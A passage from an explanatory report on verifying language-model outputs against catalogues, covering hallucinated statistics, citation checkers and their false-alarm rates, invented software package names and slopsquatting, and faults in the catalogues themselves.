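Accuracy rose from 5–17% to about 58%, but the "corrected" number was still often wrong, usually because Data Commons returned a figure for a related quantity. About 7% of the larger model's statistics were right when the Data Commons number was wrong, so replacing every number automatically would have introduced some errors. Showing both numbers avoids this but leaves the reader to choose between them.

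These results cover only the questions for which Data Commons returned something, about a quarter of the total. Often it didn't have the data. Its coverage was best for the United States and much worse elsewhere.

The project also tried retrieving tables before the model answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro then quoted about 99% of its figures correctly. Without the tables, it got 39% right, though that was out of only 28 figures. It was less reliable when drawing conclusions from the tables, getting 72% to 76% right. For example, it might leave a country out of a top five, or infer from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals. A check that compares only numbers would miss the second kind of error.

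Later systems mostly retrieve the number instead of correcting one that the model generated from its training. In December 2025, Google released a tool that lets its Gemini command-line program query Data Commons directly (Moscoe, Shah and Betts, 2025, *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension*). The IMF's *StatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes a database query and the official source supplies the figure.

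The IMF found that chatbots often gave plausible but wrong statistics. In one of its tests, ChatGPT's accuracy was 17% when each request had its own conversation, according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026). Loading the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*, which contains the relevant figures, didn't improve accuracy, which was 14%.

A model can still miscopy a number after retrieving it. *DataSTORM* (2026) checked 50 numerical claims in reports that its system had written from databases. None of the queries was clearly wrong, but 10% of the claims didn't match the table that the query had returned. To catch such errors, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes that the database attach an identifier to each value and that the model repeat the identifier next to the number. A program then compares the number with the original value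 before marking it as verified. The identifier removes the need to guess which field a claim is about, although a correct number can still appear in a misleading sentence.

### Does the film fit the request?

A blurb can be accurate in every detail and still recommend a film that is too long or isn't on any service the viewer pays for. The same fields can help catch this if the system compares them with the viewer's request instead of the blurb. *τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, June 2026) describes a test of this kind, with 60 tasks and a catalogue of 153 films from 2025 and 2026. The films were recent enough that the models were unlikely to remember them.

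Each task has constraints, such as a running time of at most 120 minutes, an age rating of G or PG-13, or availability on a particular streaming service. A program checks the recommended film's record against these constraints, so the verdict doesn't depend on another model. The assistant must also follow rules, such as not recommending something the user has already seen. In five tasks no film fits, and the right response is to say so.

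Each assistant tried every task four times. The main measure, pass^k, is the probability of succeeding in all of *k* attempts:

pass^k = (1/|*T*|) · Σ C(*c_t*, *k*) / C(*n_t*, *k*)

Here *T* is the set of tasks, *n_t* is the number of attempts at task *t*, *c_t* is the number that succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. An assistant that succeeds in three of four attempts at a task gets 0.75 for pass^1 and 0 for pass^4.

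| Assistant | pass^1 | pass^4 | Made no recommendation | Film not on the user's services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (maximum thinking) | 57% | 35% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium thinking) | 55% | 35% | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 25% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 14% | 67% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 12% | 43% | 21% |

A catalogue check could have blocked the unavailable films in the last column, including those that Qwen3-32B recommended in 21% of its attempts. It couldn't have done much about the other common failures. The weaker assistants often recommended nothing, and all of them had trouble finding out what the user wanted. A check can't enforce constraints that the user hasn't revealed. Without extended thinking, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 85% of attempts when the simulated user stated every constraint at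 the start, but in 20% when the user kept at least one constraint hidden and only rejected films that broke it.

*τ-Rec* avoids blank fields by leaving out every film whose record lacks a required value. A streaming service can't drop films from its catalogue so easily. If a family asks for a film suitable for children, the service must either leave films with no age rating out of the results or risk showing the family something unsuitable.

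## How often is a real item rejected?

The largest studies of false rejection cover scholarly references. Reference checkers look up each work that a paper cites in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and flag the ones they can't confirm. In one test, five checkers wrongly flagged between 28% and 75% of the sound references. Even a much more accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms on published papers, because very few of their references are fabricated.

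### Five tools and 104 references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr compared five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
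| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged just over half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references but missed almost half of the problematic ones. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as problematic ones, so it did no better than chance. Its developer designed it for papers in the layout of one group of conferences, which may explain the poor result.

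Badalova and Mayr trace the tools' errors to several causes. The programs misread references in PDF files, depend on databases with gaps, and run into limits on how many queries a database will answer. The scoring rules can also be harsh. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the rule that this tool applies when the title matches well but the authors don't:

confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

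Suppose a database misspells the name of one of a real paper's four authors. The title similarity is 100 and the author similarity is 75, so the confidence is 87.5. The tool can then deduct 20 points for the author mismatch and up to 20 more for a suspected fake author, which could leave 47.5. Once a first search has raised doubts, the published algorithm also flags any author missing from even one of its three databases as possibly fake, including real people.

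The test included only 71 sound references, so RefChecker's false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%. Even that range assumes that the references are independent, but a single document supplied 65 of the 104 references tested, including 26 of the 33 problematic ones.

"Problematic" also covers much more than fabrication. Badalova and Mayr included wrong titles, mismatched authors or venues, faulty DOIs and errors about whether a work had been published. A tool that looks only for nonexistent works would correctly pass a real paper with a wrong DOI, but this test would count that as a miss, which may explain some of HalluCiteChecker's misses. The tool's own paper, *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), reports that it found hallucinated citations in conference papers already known to contain them, so it gives no false-alarm rate to compare.

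### Why most alarms are false when fabrication is rare

Almost a third of the references in this test were problematic. In published papers the share is far smaller, so an alarm is much less likely to be correct. If *p* is the share of references that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose 1 reference in 100 is bad and RefChecker performs as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 references, it would flag 97 of the 100 bad ones and about 5,020 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 1.9% of the flagged references would be bad, compared with 47% in the test.

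HalluCiteChecker has a much lower false-alarm rate, but it would flag about 55 bad references and 2,790 sound ones, so again only 1.9% of its alarms would be correct. The share is the same because both tools are about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a sound one. For half of the alarms to be correct, a tool that caught every bad reference could flag only about 1% of the sound ones.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, saw the effect of rarity when they used the same checker on two kinds of citation. Their program, CiteVerifier, searches scholarly databases and then the web, and flags a citation if no title it finds has a similarity of at least 0.9. They first ran it on 331,809 citations that 13 language models generated. About half of these citations were invalid. When they checked 400 of the flagged citations by hand, 392 (98%) were invalid.

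They then ran it on 2.2 million citations from papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. After they removed text-extraction errors, 2,530 flagged citations remained. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing these and found only 739 (29%) invalid. Another 1,301 were valid, and 490 referred to websites and other non-academic sources. The figures imply that the checker flagged about 2% of the real citations in the first experiment and less than 0.1% in the second, but the second had so few invalid citations that false alarms still outnumbered them.

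Xu and colleagues looked for misses by reviewing 400 published citations that had passed, and found none invalid. This sample is too small to show that the checker missed few invalid citations. If 0.75% of the passed citations were invalid, a sample of 400 would contain no invalid ones about one time in twenty. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 16,000 invalid citations and found 739.

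Counting alarms per paper can make them more informative. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked 17,842 papers from three language technology conference series. Its program flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of these (10%).

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucination | Share |
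|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 | 82% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Mistakes in reading a PDF or matching a title seldom affect several references in the same paper, but someone who copies one unchecked reference from a language model may well copy more. An editor with little time could therefore start with the papers that have three or more flagged references. More than half of these papers contain a hallucination, but checking only them would miss two thirds of the 295 confirmed papers.

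*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share of false alarms in computing education research. Automated and manual screening flagged 464 references as suspicious, and further searches confirmed 30 of them (6%) as hallucinated. A reference counted as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably false information. Many of the other flagged references were acceptable variants, ordinary human errors or correct citations with a faulty database record.

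### References as people write them

A checker that never rejects a sound reference in one test can reject half the sound references in another. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on two sets of references. One set contained 3,586 clean records from bibliographic databases, along with altered copies of such records. The other contained 2,889 real references from manuscripts and preprints, and 467 that were fabricated or had serious errors.

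| Checker | Clean real references flagged | Real references from manuscripts flagged | Bad references from manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| GPTZero (a commercial service) | 17% | 47% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 4% | 5% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the clean references but 1,379 of the 2,889 from manuscripts. Manuscript references are often incomplete or oddly formatted, which may explain the difference. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the clean ones, so messy formatting can't be the only factor. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models didn't reliably search for a reference even when told to. These models are now several versions old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

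Shi and colleagues' system did best, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It extracts the fields of each reference, searches the web, and consults scholarly sources if the first evidence is insufficient. If 1 reference in 100 were bad, about 16% of its alarms would be correct, eight times the figure for RefChecker. However, the two systems were tested on different references, and Shi and colleagues designed the test of their own system.

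### Estimating a total from the excess

If a checker's false-alarm rate is known, one can subtract the expected false alarms from the total. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) used this approach to study 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (biomedicine).

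The check has four stages:

1. A program searches for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It finds a match for 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes entries that are unlikely to be academic references. This reduces the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. The unmatched share falls to 1.54%.
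4. A search of Google Scholar looks for works that the first index lacks.

If the researchers had stopped after the first stage and called every unmatched reference fabricated, they would have reported more than 5 million fabrications.

Some real references remain unmatched even after the fourth stage, because their titles are garbled or no major database lists them. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so language models can have invented very few of the references in earlier papers. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until then, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as the checker's own error rate. They attribute the increase since then to hallucination. They use a regression, but the idea is

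hallucinated references = *N* × (*u* − *b*)

where *N* is the number of references in a period, *u* is the share that is unmatched, and *b* is the unmatched share before 2023. This is close to the Rogan-Gladen correction for a check that misses nothing.

The excess was largest on SSRN, but PubMed Central had the most hallucinated references because it is much bigger. These are the estimates for August 2025:

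| Archive | Excess over the earlier rate | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

The method can estimate this total without determining whether any particular reference is hallucinated. Suppose that 0.5% of an archive's references were unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% are unmatched now. Of 100,000 new references, 900 are unmatched. About 500 of those would have been unmatched anyway, which leaves about 400 hallucinations. Each of the 900 therefore has about a 44% chance of being hallucinated, but the calculation can't identify which ones are, so an editor couldn't use it to reject a paper. For the same reason,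 Zhao and colleagues give each unmatched reference a probability based on its date when they study who cites hallucinated works.

The estimate depends on the checker's ordinary error rate staying the same. If authors now cite more reports that the databases don't list, or if the databases have become slower to add new papers, the method would count the extra failures as hallucinations. Some evidence supports language models being the main cause. Across arXiv subfields, the excess was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (correlation 0.44).

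The method also misses hallucinated references with real titles, because it doesn't compare authors. Zhao and colleagues expect these to be relatively few, but of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had a real title and at least some invented authors. Denny's group had searched for mismatched authors, so this share may be higher than usual. An invented title can also pass the Google Scholar stage if several papers have already cited it.

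### Starting from the identifier

Another large audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in The Lancet in May 2026, judged each reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with a PubMed number, a program retrieved the record for that number and compared it with the citation. If the two differed and the difference remained after several filters, the program searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted the reference as fabricated if the work appeared in none of them, and otherwise as a reference error, since the work was real but had the wrong number.

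The audit covered 97.1 million references from open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. It classified 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, or about 1 in 24,000. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%. If that applies to the references classified as fabricated, about 360 of them are real works. Because fabrications are so rare, 91% precision requires the system to wrongly flag only about four in every million real references.

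The audit probably missed many fabrications in keeping false alarms so low. According to HealthDay (2026), it excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A made-up paper has no number of its own, so fabrications may be especially common in that group. Some fabricated references did have a number, and a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' or archives' software attached the number of a similar real paper.

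Nobody knows how many fabrications the audit missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that a lot of detail about the methods was missing.

The two audits give very different rates for PubMed Central. Papers there have about 51 references on average, so the 0.27% excess that Zhao and colleagues found amounts to roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. The Lancet audit found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year, about 27 times fewer. It covered only open-access papers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Lancet audit relied on identifiers and probably missed many fabrications, and the excess that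 Zhao and colleagues found may include some ordinary matching failures. Neither study shows how much each contributes to the gap.

### A 17% rate that came from the checker

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any digital object, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the result in November. The new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports that 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated.

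The first version had classified 939 citations as "phantoms". None of them corresponds to a fabricated reference, and 652 are works that an automated lookup has since confirmed. İlter identifies two faults in the program that affected the count:

- The program read the references from PDF files, which often lose the spaces between words. Its rule for recognising DOIs then captured the text that followed, so it looked up a genuine DOI with the start of a web address attached. This happened in 116 of the 154 cases that it labelled "broken links". In another 33, it had cut the DOI short.
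- It extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. These contained a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

Another 208 phantoms match no reference in the papers' source files and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. The study's papers also spanned four and a half months, not the 16 reported, so there was little basis for its claim that the rate was stable over time.

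For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' submitted source files. The program now distinguishes "not found" from "not checked", so a reference no longer looks fabricated because a database failed to respond.

Even so, the automated part was poor at finding fabrications. It marked 49 references as not found or as having another work's identifier, and only five of these were fabricated. The other eight fabrications resembled real works closely enough to count as partial matches. İlter found them by reviewing 326 doubtful references. Claude helped prepare the verdicts, and no second person checked them independently.

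Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites the real paper Self-Refine with its correct arXiv number, but invents the authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. This reference would pass a check that the identifier exists.

### A test with only fabricated references

Because chimeric references often have the wrong authors, comparing authors should help to expose them. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker that does this, on the AtomGPT website. It extracts the fields of a reference with a language model, finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, and calculates a score from 0 to 100:

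score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.25 × author similarity + 0.15 × journal similarity

The checker labels a citation "verified" if it scores at least 80, "partial" if it scores 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores below 60. The test used 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The checker labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified, so it flagged 94 if partial verdicts count.

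Author mismatch was the main sign of fabrication. The average author similarity was only 8, while the average title similarity was 62 because many of the fabrications had titles close to those of real papers. Yet the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors, so a fabrication whose title exactly matches a real paper's scores at least 60 and can never be classified as "likely hallucinated".

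All six missed fabrications had nearly perfect title matches. In two of them, most or all of the authors also matched. In two others, the program failed to extract any authors and used the title score in place of the missing author score, so the title effectively counted twice. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight, or marking any reference with a low or missing author score as partial.

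The 94% detection rate may be too high for fabrications in general. GPTZero's software had flagged every citation in the set before a person confirmed it, so the set probably has too few fabrications that software misses.

The test can't measure the false-alarm rate because it contained no correct references. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100 out of 100. AtomGPT's checker could well flag some real papers, since it relies on one database. If that database lacks a paper or doesn't respond, the checker gives the paper a score of zero and labels it "likely hallucinated".

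İlter's audit suggests that author mismatches would cause false alarms too. It found 67 references whose titles resembled a real work's but whose authors seemed different. Only four were fabricated, and most of the rest were real works. How useful AtomGPT's alarms would be therefore depends on its false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured.

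## What if the catalogue itself is wrong or out of date?

Even a perfect matcher gives wrong results when the catalogue is faulty. A missing record makes the check reject a real item, and a record that doesn't belong in the catalogue makes it accept a bad one. Outdated or incorrect records can cause either error.

### Missing records

Gaps in a catalogue affect some kinds of item much more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched references in biomedical papers included work from non-English venues, with titles sometimes in the original language and sometimes translated. To avoid counting these as hallucinations, they excluded every venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This reduces false alarms, but it also excludes invented references that cite made-up journals, since those journals would rarely have appeared before.

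They also left out the 18.2% of references that had no title. A tool for checking a student's essay can't skip such references, but it can mark them as unchecked.

### Old lists of software packages

When a programmer asks a language model for code, the answer often names packages to install, and some of them don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues measured this on 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

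*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. The first version, from May, compared the package names with fixed lists from 2025. In November, Churilov checked the names again in the live registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The table gives the share of package mentions that each method counted as hallucinated.

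| Model | Fixed lists | Live registries and other corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| Commercial models of 2024 (average) | 5.2% | Not rechecked |
| Open models of 2024 (average) | 21.7% | Not rechecked |

Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, but stale lists explain only a small part of the drop. These are the reasons why Churilov removed 1,592 of the 7,955 apparent hallucinations:

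| Reason | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| The name was the correct import name of a real package | 906 |
| No registry would accept the name | 305 |
| The package existed but the old list lacked it | 299 |
| The live check gave no clear answer | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

Import names cause trouble because they can differ from package names. A programmer installs "opencv-python" but writes "import cv2". A newer package list would not have fixed this. Updating the lists alone would have removed about 4% of the apparent hallucinations, not 20%.

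The same is true of the names that all five models invented. The reported count fell from 127 to 104, but 127 was a miscount, and the count from the stored data was 139. Of the 35 names that dropped out of those 139, 26 were correct import names and only five were packages missing from the old lists.

The 2024 figures haven't had the same corrections, so the fixed-list column is probably the fairer comparison. By that measure, commercial models had hardly improved by April 2026, while DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the new test, did far better than the open models of 2024.

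The rates also depend on the task. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models 189 ordinary programming tasks that used mainstream libraries. After accounting for import names, they found almost no invented packages.

A stale list can also contain items that no longer exist. At least 23 of the names suggested by Churilov's models once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. A check against a list saved before the removal would still accept them. For 13 of the names, even a live lookup finds a record, because npm replaced the malware with a placeholder.

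A live lookup can give the wrong answer because the catalogue is newer than the model's output. By November, someone had registered 25 of the names that did not exist when the models generated them. A simple lookup would have counted these as real packages, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's output.

### When someone registers an invented name

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that language models tend to invent. A developer who trusts the model's suggestion may then install whatever the registrant put there, which can be malware. An existence check doesn't protect against this, because the package now exists.

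Invented names can spread widely. In a January 2026 case, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered "react-codeshift", a name that coding agents had repeatedly made up by combining the names of two real packages. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) reports that the case involved 237 GitHub repositories. Attackers can also register invented web addresses, as SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes.

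So far, few invented names seem to have been registered. In Churilov's study, 25 of 2,282 names (1.1%) were newly registered over about six months. At least one of the packages contained malware. Others may belong to defenders who reserved a name so that attackers couldn't use it. Churilov had also accidentally published the list of names common to all five models, and it stayed public for those six months. Only one of its 104 names was registered, about the same share as among the unpublished names. But the study was too small to detect an effect of publication unless it raised the share to roughly 10%.

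Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, report a much higher figure. They tested two small Llama models on 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names. Their detector flagged 179 package names, half of which were already on PyPI.

This doesn't mean that attackers had registered half of the names. Of the 90 flagged names on PyPI, 46 were "pil" or "faiss", which correct programs use to import the real packages Pillow and faiss-cpu. So some of the flagged code was probably correct. Raj and Sahu also acknowledge that they haven't checked whether all the other packages are poor imitations or just obscure projects.

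Still, a registered name can lead to the wrong package without any attack. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up "tabula", a name from Raj and Sahu's study that a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package of that name, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The package for PDF files is "tabula-py".

### Using package metadata

Raj and Sahu's detector first looks for the name on PyPI. If it finds a package, a classifier examines eight features from the name and two from the package's metadata. The metadata features are the number of listed maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub, where many projects keep their code. These two provide 82% of the information that the classifier uses.

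The detector also has a hand-made list of 24 import names and the packages they belong to. It checks this list only if PyPI has no package with the import name. If it checked the list first, someone could register a package called "cv2" and the detector would accept it as an alias for the real one. This order causes false alarms on names such as "pil", because they are on PyPI and the detector never checks the list for them.

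Hillah and colleagues look for packages that are less than 180 days old and have a single release, no named author, or a summary of at most one word. They tested these signals with 100 requests for obscure or invented libraries. The signals raised ten alarms that an existence check would not have raised, but all ten concerned the same two packages. Nobody has shown that either package is malicious, and at least one had been requested by name.

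The study treats any package on PyPI as real, so by its own labels all ten alarms were false. Its statistical test shows that the two detectors disagree, but not that the extra alarms are useful. The system gives one of the packages a 30% probability of being a problem, compared with about 98% for a name that isn't on PyPI. A developer could send the first kind to a person for review and block the second. However, the researchers based the 30% on their own judgement rather than on data.

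### Wrong records

An error in a catalogue record can make the check reject a correct fact or accept a false one. Such errors can be systematic. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, notes that Google Scholar sometimes shows the wrong year for a paper because it has merged an early draft with the published version.

Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* points out that DOIs can also become obsolete when content changes hands, so a citation that was correct when the author wrote it may later fail.

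Catalogues also make matching mistakes. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Google Scholar had apparently linked a false reference to a real work, and a check that relied on that link would pass the reference.

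### Invented papers that gain a record

A paper that doesn't exist can get into a catalogue if enough people cite it. This happened long before language models. The publisher Elsevier once made up a reference called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format citations. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) reports that nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it.

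Tay explains that Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to works it already has. If it can't find a match, it may create a record from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but it also gives invented works a record. Tay describes one nonexistent paper with 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

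Searching the web may not expose a fake paper either. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about one, the response stated that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake. Newer models may do better, but their searches will still return the same pages.

Language models are adding wrong records to catalogues. Zhao and colleagues found that, among references they couldn't trace to a publication, a steadily growing share since 2024 had Google Scholar records based only on citations. In biology preprints that later appeared in journals, about 85% of the invented references remained in the published version.

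Zhao and colleagues therefore count a citation-only record as real only if at least three papers cite it. This prevents an invented reference from passing just because Google Scholar has indexed the paper being checked. The threshold wouldn't exclude the works with 43 and nearly 400 citations, and a much higher one would reject real but obscure works. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar avoid the problem by not creating records from unmatched references, according to Tay, but they therefore lack some real works that Google Scholar lists.

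### Machine-generated books and articles

Book catalogues have a different problem, in that people may treat a record as a sign of quality. An existence check correctly passes a machine-generated book that has a record, because the book exists.

Ball (2026), in *"AI slop" in Library Databases*, describes a student who chose an apparently machine-generated web article as a credible source because it was in the library catalogue. The article had entered the catalogue through two commercial databases, ABI/INFORM and Nexis Uni. LexisNexis, which runs Nexis Uni, told the library that it contained no AI content.

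Similar material has reached other indexes. Maiberg (2024) searched Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT at the time, and found dozens of books containing it (*Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*). Some were about AI, but most in the first eight pages of results seemed to be machine-generated books on other subjects. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* reports that such books have also entered public libraries through the e-book suppliers Hoopla and OverDrive.

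These books could also weaken existence checks, as slopsquatting does. If someone self-published a machine-written novel called *Nightshade Market*, that title from the Sun-Times list would have a real catalogue record. It would pass a check of the title alone, but a check of the author would still fail unless the publisher had also used Min Jin Lee's name.

### What the remedies cost

Live lookups deal with most stale records, but they take time and sometimes fail. Churilov's program sent at most one request a second to each server and needed about two and a half hours for 14,821 requests. It marked a package as absent only if two different lookups failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a server gave an error or the lookups disagreed, it marked the package as "unknown". A coding assistant can check a few names in seconds, but it can't wait 12 hours for a second round.

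The lookups should also require an exact name. PyPI has about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million, so a rule that allows for typing errors would often match an invented name to a real package by chance. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are a single-character edit away from a registered package.

Accepting only records above a minimum age gives registries and users time to discover bad packages, but it also rejects good new ones. Raj and Sahu expect their detector to treat new packages as suspicious for months. This would be a bigger problem for films, since many viewers want the latest releases.

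It also helps to know where a record came from. A record that a publisher supplied is better evidence than one that Google Scholar built from a citation. But some provenance labels depend on the supplier's honesty. 404 Media reports that libraries using Hoopla can exclude AI-generated books only if the publisher has labelled them.

Curated lists take staff time and leave more gaps. TechSpot contrasts OverDrive, which lets libraries choose their titles, with Hoopla, which gives them its whole catalogue. Selection doesn't guarantee quality. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes a librarian who ordered a children's book about rabbits from a publisher she didn't know, even though the catalogue showed only the book's cover.

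Lists of known malware can't be complete, because someone has to find a malicious package before adding it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that a single campaign put almost 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. Registries can also block names in advance, as PyPI does for some, but 41 of the names Churilov reported were still open to registration under PyPI's rules.

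### Should two catalogues have to agree?

Using a second catalogue can reduce either kind of error, but usually at the expense of the other. Suppose that catalogue A wrongly rejects 10% of real titles and accepts 5% of invented ones, while catalogue B rejects 20% and accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, the results for 1,000 real and 1,000 invented titles are:

| Rule for accepting a title | Real titles rejected | Invented titles accepted |
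|---|---|---|
| A lists it | 100 | 50 |
| B lists it | 200 | 100 |
| Both list it | 280 | 5 |
| At least one lists it | 20 | 145 |

In general, if the false-rejection rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the false-acceptance rates are *a*₁ and *a*₂, requiring both catalogues to agree gives

false acceptance = *a*₁*a*₂

false rejection = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂

Compared with using catalogue A alone, requiring both catalogues to list a title cuts the number of invented titles that pass from 50 to 5, but almost triples the number of real titles that fail. That might be acceptable for a package installer, because one bad package can do a lot of damage. A tool used to accuse students of fabrication should accept a title if either catalogue lists it.

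A third option is to have a person review the titles on which the catalogues disagree. Only 5 invented titles would then pass automatically and only 20 real ones would fail, but there would be 400 titles to review, a fifth of the total.

Real catalogues are rarely independent. Tay notes that OpenAlex used to include only works it could match to Crossref, so finding a paper in both was little better than finding it in one. If B had copied all of A's false records, requiring agreement would let through 50 invented titles instead of 5. Missing records overlap too, because an obscure work is often missing from both. If B lacked every real title that A lacks, accepting a title from either catalogue would reject 100 real titles instead of 20. Churilov's two lookups query the same registry, so they protect against failed requests but not bad records.

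Raj and Sahu's results show that requiring signals to agree can make detection much worse, although their two signals come from one record. Accepting a package if it had either a listed maintainer or a GitHub link gave an average F1 of 0.99 for detecting invented names. Requiring both gave 0.55, because many real packages lack one or the other. The seven test sets had only 2 to 12 invented names each, so neither figure is precise. Raj and Sahu also didn't test packages whose owners had filled in convincing metadata, which the more lenient rule would probably accept.

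## Is it better to restrict the model than to check it afterwards?

Restricting a model to catalogue items guarantees that it recommends only those items, and can also make its recommendations more accurate. It is usually the better choice for a shop that runs its own model. Checking afterwards suits people who use another company's model, or who deal with items that no catalogue lists completely, such as scholarly papers. A restricted model still needs some checks, because it can get the facts about a real item wrong.

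### Keeping titles inside the catalogue

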